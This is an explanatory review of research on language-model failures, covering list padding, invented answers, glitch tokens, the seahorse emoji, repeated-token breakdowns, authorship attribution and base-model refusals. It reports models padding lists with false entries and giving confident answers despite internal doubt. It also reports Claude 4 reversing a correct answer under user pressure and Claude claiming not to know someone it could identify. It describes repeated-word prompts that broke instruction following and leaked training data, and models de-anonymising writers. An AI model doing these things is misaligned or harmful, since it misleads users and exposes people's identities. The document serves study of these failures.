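In another trial, the prompts for the base models began with three short lists that ended once the true answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo changed little, but Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often moved on to another subject, so the format had evidently caused some of their inventions. Nearly all the chat-tuned models invented more when asked to list only facts they were sure of.

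Putting all the answers in the prompt can separate the pressure to fill a list from lack of knowledge. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) had eight open models extract items from 558 short documents. Some prompts included a template that set a minimum number of entries. When the minimum was three and an email contained only one request, Qwen3.5 9B listed the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

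When documents had too few items, stating a minimum of three or five raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. The minimum did not lengthen the lists when there were enough items. Even on documents where a model had given exactly the right list without a minimum, it padded 35% of its lists when given one. About 63% of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as the sign-off, and about 30% were invented.

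Asking a model for more answers can therefore lead it to give false ones even when it has all the information it needs. Lack of knowledge may add to the problem when a model has to answer from memory. Pipis and colleagues offer some evidence that models repeat themselves more on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems in a mathematics contest and 13% of responses to the easiest.

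### Whether the ordering still holds

Results from newer models only partly fit the ordering. Pipis and colleagues found that smaller reasoning models looped more at low temperature, with rates of 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 37% for a 32-billion-parameter one. But *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which tested open and closed models on several sets of problems, found no significant correlation between looping and size. Loops of whole statements were common mainly in reasoning models and negligible in base and ordinary chat-tuned ones, so further training can bring repetition back.

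Failure rates also vary by model family. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), degenerate text appeared in 10.3% of outputs from Qwen models and 1.9% of those from DeepSeek models. Strong closed models can also loop. *LZ Penalty* (2025) includes a screenshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro looping in a coding tool.

The relation to model size is not as simple for invention. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) combined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counted how often chat-tuned models answered questions about them instead of declining. The table gives results for two questions about invented names of events, works and places. The last column averages the rates for four types of question about both terms and names.

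| Model | Does it exist? | Where was it? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.5% | 24.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 18.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.5% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.0% | 43.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Qwen3 models invented answers less often as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then much more often at 32 billion. The larger Llama model invented answers more often than the smaller one, consistent with the 2024 ordering. But a model can also get a low rate by declining too often, since the small Llama and Qwen models with the best scores also declined more questions about things that exist.

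A model is more likely to make up an answer when the question assumes that the thing exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 3% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, and on 35% when asked what they meant. The model often had the knowledge it needed to decline, but did not use it when asked for a meaning.

Post-training now has a large effect on whether a model declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined such questions at nearly the same rate. In most categories, supervised fine-tuning and preference training made a model more likely to decline than its base version, but they made it worse at declining questions with missing details,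 such as the dog's weight.

This differs from the earlier finding that chat tuning led to more invented answers, and the early stopping of Llama 3 70B fits the newer pattern. Training for reasoning undid some of the gain, as two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the chat-tuned models they came from. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite.

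Closed models from 2025 also differ widely in how often they guess. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only when confident. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 22 for Haiku. General ability did not reliably predict how often a model would guess.

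These tests don't cover the strongest models of 2026. Barali and Paudel cite a small 2026 test by Usman that required a list of a minimum length from a source text containing no true answers. GPT-5.5, a closed model, invented content in only 3 of 20 trials, so some newer models can avoid inventing answers under a requirement that led older models to do so.

Other recent models still fail to act on signs that they should stop. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often don't say when one is unsolvable. Barali and Paudel found that turning reasoning on made Qwen3.5 9B pad its lists more, even though its reasoning mentioned the shortage in nearly nine out of ten padded outputs.

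A model can also decline and repeat itself in the same response. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, given a garbled string of characters, wrote that it should ask for clarification, then kept analysing the string for more than 19,000 tokens until it reached the output limit. A Qwen3.5 model in the same study settled on a short request for clarification and labelled it final, then kept returning to that ending.

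## Glitch tokens and the seahorse emoji: words a model cannot read or write

A model that can write a sensible page on almost any subject may fail to read or write a single word or symbol. In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space, and answered "distribute" instead.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding this string by accident. A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and tokens with related meanings usually have similar vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the vectors into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few odd strings kept coming up, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They learned little from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings.

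They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, to repeat the strings. Some replies were evasions, such as "I can't hear you", and others were unrelated words, such as "dog" for " DevOnline". When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model replied "You're a jerk."

Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the same way to find out how many had this effect. The model repeated all but a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. They judged about 133 of the 374 "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group was mostly pieces of common words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". A person reading quickly might make the same mistake, but would not read " DevOnline" as "dog".

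The replies also varied under greedy decoding, which should always produce the same text from the same prompt. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta wrote "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic could decide which scored highest.

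### How a token misses its training

Developers set the vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is common in the sample can become a token, however rare it is elsewhere.

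A single file can add odd tokens to a model's vocabulary. StarCoder2 is a family of models for writing code, and the sample of text used to build its vocabulary is public. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that several Swiss German words had become StarCoder2 tokens because of one file that listed solutions to a word game by dialect.

The developers then train the model on a different body of text. Many of the odd tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3's shared vocabulary look like Reddit usernames, code from online shops or game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the sample used to build the vocabulary included pages with such strings, while the more carefully selected training text left many of those pages out.

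Merging also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens. The token " TheNitrome" was an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it wherever the full name occurs, so the fragment hardly ever appears alone.

A token missing from the training text causes separate problems in reading and writing. When a model reads a token, it looks up the token's input vector. The model learns this vector only from text that contains the token, so an absent token's vector stays at its small random starting values unless something else changes it. Many developers use weight decay, which does change it by shrinking the model's parameters slightly at every training step. If each step multiplies a vector by 0.99999, less than 1% of its length remains after 500,000 steps, and the model receives almost no information from the token.

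To write a token, the model uses an output vector. It multiplies this vector with h, its internal vector at the last layer, to get the token's score, and then converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities. Ignoring refinements, each training step changes the output vector of token i by

−η (p_i − y_i) h

Here η is the size of the step, p_i is the probability the model gave the token, and y_i is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never comes next, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from h. The model learns to give it a very low score in any context.

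GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for reading and writing tokens. Training pushes the vectors for its unseen tokens in much the same direction, which fits the clusters of odd strings that Rumbelow and Watkins found. This similarity may also explain why models sometimes confuse one glitch token with another. When asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", davinci-instruct-beta answered that the string was "SpaceEngineers", another glitch token.

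A person who has never seen "SolidGoldMagikarp" can copy it letter by letter. A model that receives the whole string as one token doesn't see the letters, so if that token's vector is meaningless, the model has no other way to tell what the string is.

### How common glitch tokens are

Land and Bartolo used these two effects to find glitch tokens automatically. In models with separate tables for reading and writing, they looked for unusually short input vectors. In models with one table, they averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for other vectors pointing in the same direction.

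They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make almost any normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. To check whether testing only the top 2% was enough, they ran the test on all 49,575 suitable tokens of OLMo 1.7, whose training data is public. The full test found 191 under-trained tokens, and testing only the top 2% found 175. The length of a token's input vector also correlated closely with how often the token occurred in the training data.

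| Model | Vocabulary size | Under-trained tokens found | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
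| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

Pythia and OLMo provide the best evidence for the cause. Both use a vocabulary built from the Pile, but Pythia was trained on the Pile and OLMo on other text. OLMo has almost 13 times as many under-trained tokens as Pythia. Similarly, GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

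Model size has no consistent effect on the number of under-trained tokens. The larger Gemma and Llama 3 models have fewer than the smaller ones, but in Llama 2 the number rises from 20 at 7 billion parameters to 32 at 70 billion.

The vectors of closed models are not public, so Land and Bartolo could only ask these models to repeat suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some repeated the wrong string and then could not tell it from the right one. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with new glitch tokens, several of which seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Some strings caused trouble for Claude 2.1, but none did for the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different vocabulary. Glitch tokens can also suggest which model another was derived from. One of Mistral's closed models could not repeat strings that typically cause trouble in Llama 2, which supports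 other evidence that it was derived from Llama 2.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these tests don't show how common glitch tokens are in models from 2025 and 2026. The cause can recur whenever developers reuse an old vocabulary or build one from unrepresentative text. Developers can easily check for it, and Land and Bartolo recommend doing so after a small trial run, before the main training.

### The emoji that doesn't exist

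Cohere's model Command R has over 1,400 emojis in its vocabulary that its tokenizer never uses when splitting text, so the model never learned them. Models have the reverse problem with the seahorse emoji, which they treat as real although no token or combination of tokens can produce it.

According to SeahorseBench, a website that tests models on this question, the problem became widely known on 6 September 2025, when an X user posted an example from GPT-5. In another reply that circulated online, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp and a horse, rejecting each in turn. It then gave a jellyfish as its final answer and rejected that too.

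Theia Vogel, a self-described independent AI researcher, investigated the cause with the logit lens, a method introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Normally, a model compares its internal vector with the output vectors only after the last layer. The tutorial *The logit lens* points out that the same calculation can use the vector from any layer. The logit lens does this after every layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.

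In Vogel's account, the layers build up a representation that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* gives the same explanation and credits it to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model needs an internal vector similar to the output vector for "hello". When it tries to write a seahorse emoji, it makes a vector for "seahorse plus emoji", which would be the right approach if the emoji existed.

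Suppose, for example, that each vector has only three numbers, which measure how horse-like, how marine and how emoji-like something is, and that the model's internal vector is (1, 1, 2). The model computes each score by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the products.

| Possible output | Output vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 2) | 5 | 41% |
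| Tropical fish emoji | (0, 1, 2) | 5 | 41% |
| Pizza emoji | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 15% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2% |

A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 2) would score 6 and get 53% of the probability. Without it, the probabilities of the real tokens must still add up to 1, so the software picks a horse or a fish. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and many emojis take more than one token, but the output step can still only choose tokens from the vocabulary.

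The wrong emoji then becomes part of the text the model reads. A tropical fish after "here is the seahorse emoji" is an obvious mistake, and the most likely continuation is a correction. But the correction leads up to the seahorse emoji again, so the model makes the same kind of representation and the software picks another wrong emoji.

Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a different explanation by a user named van der Meulen, who thinks the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and "sea" leads it to marine-life emojis. He agrees that the corrections follow a common pattern in the training text. But models routinely read words in pieces without losing their meaning. If splitting were the main problem, a model that split "jellyfish" in two should also struggle with the jellyfish emoji, which exists. The technology news site Futurism instead points to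 the models' tendency to please the user. That might explain why a model agrees that the emoji exists, but not why it then writes a fish.

The corrections may also depend on more than a common pattern of words. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 146 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic because researchers had altered its internal activity, then corrected itself with phrases such as "Wait, that's not right". Internal features associated with self-correction were already active during the off-topic text. Something similar may happen after a wrong emoji, although Llama could return to its topic, while there is no seahorse emoji for a model to return to.

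#### People who remember it too

Many people also believe there is a seahorse emoji. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons Vogel gives for the same error in models. They may have learned it from people, or they may have arrived at it independently because so many other sea creatures have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Vogel also compares the case to the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. The name comes from people who remembered Nelson Mandela dying decades before his death in 2013. Since many people also misremember a seahorse emoji, claims that it exists are a good imitation of human writing, and a model that predicts human text should give them some probability.

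The imitation breaks down when the model tries to produce the seahorse emoji. Someone who wrongly remembers the emoji will look through the keyboard, fail to find it and conclude that it is missing or that they were mistaken, without sending a wrong emoji first. When people say the wrong word and correct themselves, the right word usually exists and they find it after a try or two. A model using ordinary decoding can't search through its vocabulary before it writes, and it can't take back a token afterwards. A model that reasons before it answers has a better chance of getting this right, because it can make its mistakes in the reasoning and then answer that there is no such emoji.

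### One word repeated a thousand times

An ordinary word can also cause a breakdown if it is repeated enough times. When asked to repeat one word many times, models often start correctly and then switch to unrelated text. For example, after a long run of the word "poem", Llama 1 began writing about the Industrial Revolution in the United States. It soon got stuck repeating that the country was growing rapidly.

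This seems to contradict the self-reinforcement that sustains repetition loops, in which each copy of a sentence makes the next more likely. The explanation is a different mechanism, the attention sink. An attention head's weights on the tokens must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. Most models learn to put the spare weight on the first token of the text, which adds little to the result. This seems to help them write fluently.

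Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out how Llama 2 recognises the first token. Heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. They can't attend to later tokens, so at the first token they can attend only to that token, which marks it as the first. A few neurons in the next layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector, and heads in later layers then give that token a lot of weight.

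A long run of one word produces the same mark. Suppose a prompt has k tokens before the run, the run has n copies of the word, and a head gives each prompt token r times as much weight as each copy. The prompt's share of the total weight is

kr / (kr + n)

With five prompt tokens and an r of 20, the prompt's share of the weight is 50% after 100 copies, 9% after 1,000 and 2% after 4,000. The rest goes to copies of the same word. Position encoding affects how much weight each copy gets but not what the head takes from it, so every copy contributes the same information. The head's output therefore becomes almost the same as if the word stood alone as the first token. Yona and colleagues prove that the two cases become indistinguishable as the number of copies grows.

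The neurons then respond to the later copies as they would to the first token of a text. Heads in later layers give these copies far too much weight, which disrupts the model's processing. The effect took about 450 copies in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The context window limits how many copies a model can read, and GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens could hold only about a quarter of the number required for Llama 3.

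To test this explanation, Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons, and the abnormally large vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated words. They wrote a patch that holds one neuron at its ordinary value for every token after the first. With the patch, Llama 1 kept repeating "company" as asked. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than two points in the three models they checked. A filter that detects only repeated words would be less effective, because some mixtures of different tokens activate the same neurons.

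The explanation is incomplete. Some words, including "dust", produced no attention sink in Llama 2 however often they were repeated, and the first layer worked differently in the other models. The explanation is also better at showing why the model stops repeating the word than why it writes what it does instead. Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that this output can include text memorised from the training data, and Yona and colleagues say the link to attention sinks is still unclear.

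Someone who repeats a word for long enough may lose count, get bored or find that the word starts to sound meaningless, but none of these would make them start giving a history lesson.

### Whether chat tuning causes or hides the breakdowns

Glitch tokens come from the vocabulary and pretraining, and they occur in base models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J. Chat tuning is unlikely to fix them, because it keeps the vocabulary and a token that is almost absent from the pretraining text will probably also be rare in a much smaller set of conversations. But tuning does affect how models respond to these tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins quote janus's observation that the instruction-tuned models were "particularly deranged" when given them. Such models have learned to reply to a speaker, and "I can't hear you" is a natural reply to someone whose words didn't come through.

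Developers can also hide the problem. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, while davinci-instruct-beta still behaved strangely. OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT responded to the strings without giving the tokens proper training.

The repeated-word breakdown doesn't depend on chat tuning either. Yona and colleagues found the neurons behind it in the base versions of Llama 1 and 2 and in chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Chat tuning normally hides the base model's habit of continuing any kind of document, but a long run of one word can bring that habit back. Such a run made ChatGPT stop following instructions and write unrelated text.

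Chat tuning probably contributes most to the seahorse failure. A base model could continue a question about the emoji with a forum thread in which people argue over whether it ever existed. A chat-tuned model has to answer, and the answer requires the emoji itself. As with the made-up names in PhantomBench, a request that assumes something exists makes it harder for the model to decline. A model can also abandon a correct answer when questioned. In one conversation posted online, Claude 4 tried a unicorn and an octopus, then wrote that there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked if it was sure, it wrote that there was one after all and produced a wave emoji.

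Further training could also fix the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes the fish emoji gets a low score, so it can learn to say that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist. Comparing matched base and chat-tuned models on the same request would show how much of the failure comes from the tuning.

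## Guessing who is writing: when a model takes its own text for a machine's

A model continuing a text that contains a wrong emoji or a repeated sentence can use the mistake as evidence about who is writing. Next-token training rewards such inferences, because knowing which blogger wrote a post helps predict the rest of it. Ordinary decoding doesn't mark which words came from a person and which from the model, so the model can draw the same inferences from its own output.

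### Naming an author from an unseen text

Janus tested a base version of GPT-4 on two comments from an online discussion, one by the essayist Gwern Branwen and one by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Each prompt was a comment followed by the words "comment by". After Gwern's comment, the model gave a probability of 85% to the first token of "gwern" and 7% to the first token of "Gwern", for a total of 92%. After Barnes's comment, it gave her name about 6%, which is still high for one name among everyone who writes comments.

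Before publishing a post, the blogger dynomight asked ten chat-tuned models who had written it. Kimi K2 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave the right name. Five models answered Scott Alexander, a better-known blogger, and the other three each named somebody else. A commenter then gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the post followed by "Author:", and the model wrote "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". Further samples also named dynomight with extra i's, a spelling that may come from an old subscription form on the blog.

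The five identical wrong answers look like the narrowing that chat tuning causes, but this is an anecdote about one post. The chat-tuned models answered a question while the base model completed a byline, and nobody tested the base and chat-tuned versions of the same model. The answers were also unstable. When dynomight reran the test with a hint that the author was not Scott Alexander, Kimi K2 changed its correct answer to "A".

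Newer chat-tuned models are much better at guessing who wrote a text. In *i can never talk to an ai anonymously*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) describes giving unpublished drafts to several chatbots in April 2026. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words, while ChatGPT guessed a different writer. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude claimed not to know who he was but reliably named him from his prose.

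Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this on a large scale. They gave chat-tuned models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or list of candidates. One collection held 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference, which never published the reviewers' names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model, for 5%. On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31%.

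Accuracy rose with the amount of a person's writing that the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 2% of comments by users who had not posted in the same part of Reddit during the previous year, and 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts there. Knowing who works on a subject explains only part of the results. Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of 34 recent papers when given five keywords about each, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The full text also contains references and technical details, so the last gain doesn't measure style alone.

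Reasoning helped most with people who were slightly familiar to the model. On Reddit users whose names Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. A base model completing a byline can't reason first, because the name is the next thing it writes. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning weakens author recognition, but tuning clearly doesn't remove it.

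*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that open models did poorly when asked to choose an author from a list of names alone, but that samples of each candidate's writing helped.

A model can also use its knowledge of an author to write like them. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, giving it only each username and the part of Reddit to write for, then asked the same model who had written the imitations. It named the imitated user for 74 of the 166 users it rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 it neither rated as familiar nor had recognised.

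### A loop that turns into an essay about GPT-2

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Janus' GPT Wrangling* includes documentation that janus generated with GPT-3 for Loom, janus's tool for choosing among a model's continuations. Partway through, GPT-3 wrote "and" on six lines in a row, then continued, "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model." In a forum comment, janus writes that GPT-3 sometimes infers that it is GPT-2 when it starts to loop.

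Neither Alexander nor janus says how often this happens, and the sample is weaker evidence than it looks. The documentation had already mentioned an AI, and the line just before the loop attributed what followed to "the computer", so there were other cues that the text was machine-written.

A made-up example shows how strong the evidence from a loop alone could be. Suppose that one document in 1,000 in the training text is machine-written, and that such a loop occurs in one in 10 of those but in only one in 100,000 human documents. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a machine wrote a document containing the loop:

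odds after the loop = odds before × (rate in machine text / rate in human text)

= (1 / 999) × (0.1 / 0.00001) ≈ 10

Such a loop raises the probability of a machine author from 0.1% to about 91%. About ten out of eleven training documents with a loop like this would be machine-written, so a model with a low log loss has to predict what usually comes next in those documents. It can do so without explicitly calculating the probability.

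Suppose that a remark about language models comes next in 5% of machine-written documents and never in human ones. Its probability was 0.005% before the loop and is about 4.5% after it, roughly 900 times higher. Most loops will still continue without such a remark, because each copy also makes the next copy more likely. But if the software picks the remark, the text then includes a statement that a language model wrote it, and every later prediction depends partly on that statement.

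GPT-3's training text could discuss GPT-2 but not GPT-3, which did not exist yet. Janus warns that a model that mistakes its own text for a weaker model's tends to get stuck in weaker behaviour. If the most likely continuation is more text by GPT-2, it includes GPT-2's mistakes.

### How one mistake changes what follows

Other errors can lead a model to change genre without suggesting that a machine wrote the text. Astral Codex Ten describes a story set in the Victorian era in which GPT-3 had a character take out her cell phone. Few people would write this by accident, so a human author who wrote it would most likely be writing science fiction or describing a dream or a simulation. GPT-3 then had the characters discuss the inconsistencies in their world and whether it was real. In some of janus's stories, the characters concluded that some kind of fiction engine was writing them. The post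 calls the longest example a rigged demo, because janus had repeatedly chosen among continuations to produce it.

The best measurements of how a few tokens redirect a text come from experiments that control how it begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first tokens of a base model's answers and let it write the rest. When the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had to begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 42% to 78%. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, so starting with it makes the model more likely to write careful working than a bare answer.

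To test this explanation, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the mid-training data and trained the model again. Accuracy on answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Before the change, the same opening had led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets.

The word's position also mattered. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of an answer's first or second paragraph, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 38% without it. Accuracy fell to between 23% and 30% when they inserted it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs. The model's internal states briefly became more like those for reasoning traces, then changed back. A cell phone may likewise have more effect on the second page of a Victorian story than on the two hundredth, where there is far more evidence of an ordinary historical novel. A repetition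 loop can outweigh even a long context because each copy adds new evidence.

A surprising token can also make a model less certain without pointing to any particular kind of author. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, added single tokens to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If H is the entropy before the added token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise (its negative log probability), the results roughly fitted

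(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are fitted numbers. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, β was near zero, so a token exactly as surprising as expected left the entropy about the same, while a more surprising one raised it. Higher entropy makes another odd token more likely under pure sampling, which may contribute to the drift of long samples into nonsense.

### Inference or recall

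Alexander's own explanation for the remark about GPT-2 is simpler. GPT-3's training text included web pages that quoted GPT-2's loops and then explained that a language model had produced them. Many of the long repetitions in the training text would have been on such pages, so GPT-3 may have merely continued the text as those pages do.

This overlaps with the account based on Bayes' rule, because a model can only learn how common loops are in machine text from documents that contain some. The accounts differ in whether the model can apply what it has learned to new evidence. A machine-like error that nobody had quoted before the model's training should make remarks about language models more likely if the model infers the author more generally, but not if it only recalls pages about loops. If it infers the author, the same loop should also make such remarks less likely under a song title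 than elsewhere, because people repeat words in songs too.

Researchers could also edit the training data, as Wang and colleagues did with "okay". They could remove every page that quotes a looping model, keep other machine-written text, and train the model again. If the model's remarks after loops come from recalling those pages, they should disappear. If they come from general inference, some should remain, provided that the other machine text contained enough related evidence. The existing anecdotes don't show which explanation is right, and the example from Loom's documentation fits both.

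### Base models trained on chatbot text

Today's base models learn from a web with far more machine-written text than it used to have. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. This share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026. Filtering for quality doesn't remove such text. Desai and colleagues cite a finding that 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 were AI-generated.

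With a higher starting probability, weaker evidence can point to a machine. The table applies Bayes' rule to the made-up loop and to one use of the word "tapestry", which GPT-4o used 155 times as often as people did in the comparison by Reinhart and colleagues. The percentages are only illustrative because the calculation assumes that all machine-written text overuses the word this much.

| Evidence | Probability of a machine author if 1 document in 1,000 is machine-written | Probability if 1 in 4 is |
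|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 25% |
| One "tapestry" | 13% | 98% |
| The loop | 91% | 99.97% |

A base model that happens to sample one such word could therefore start predicting a chatbot's text, which would contain more of the same words. This could plausibly explain why a recent base model slips into an assistant's style, but the explanation isn't needed when the training data also includes ready-made assistant dialogues, as Olmo 3's does.

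Claims to be ChatGPT could arise in the same way. If most chatbot transcripts in the training text come from ChatGPT, then "ChatGPT" is the most likely answer when someone in a transcript asks a bot its name. The evidence for base models is still anecdotal, and the available counts come from deployed models. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 deployed models named the wrong developer, and that the most common false answer was OpenAI, given by five models. *STEMMA* (2026) also found that models that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

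#### Refusals without chat tuning

There is better data on refusals in base models. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a dialogue with an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat-tuned versions. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some.

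Chatbot text in the training data can't fully explain this. Llama 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer base models often resembled a chatbot's. Kissane and colleagues found that removing one direction from the newer models' internal states almost eliminated their refusals. Removing the corresponding direction from Llama 1 did not have this effect, which suggests that the newer models refuse in a different way.

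An informal follow-up in the post's comments reports that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, another model from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, so that the assistant seemed to be speaking, the model refused all of them, though sometimes by claiming not to understand. Another commenter remarks that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant.

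Developers can also cause refusals through the pretraining data. Some filter out unsafe text, which leaves fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) goes further and turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses. So when a recent base model refuses, its training data may have contained similar refusals.

#### Recognising their own output

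Most evidence suggests that later base models can't recognise their own writing when it lacks obvious faults, such as the loops that may have let GPT-3 recognise machine text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) summarises work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which the chat-tuned Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in various tasks but the base model did poorly. But asking a base model puts it at a disadvantage, because it has not learned to answer questions about itself.

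Asvin G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by measuring the entropy of models' next-token predictions as they read various texts. The chat-tuned Llama 3.1 70B was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading those of four other models. The base version showed almost no difference, but the answers treated as its own were written by the chat-tuned version. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is a better test because each version also read text it had written itself. The base model again showed essentially no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to other positions, and reinforcement learning made it larger.

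The base model may have shown no effect partly because its writing is less predictable than the other texts in the comparison, which all came from chat-tuned models. Greater certainty also doesn't prove that a model can tell who wrote the text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 70B can identify its own text from a sentence or two, but argues that the model is recognising the assistant character that post-training created.

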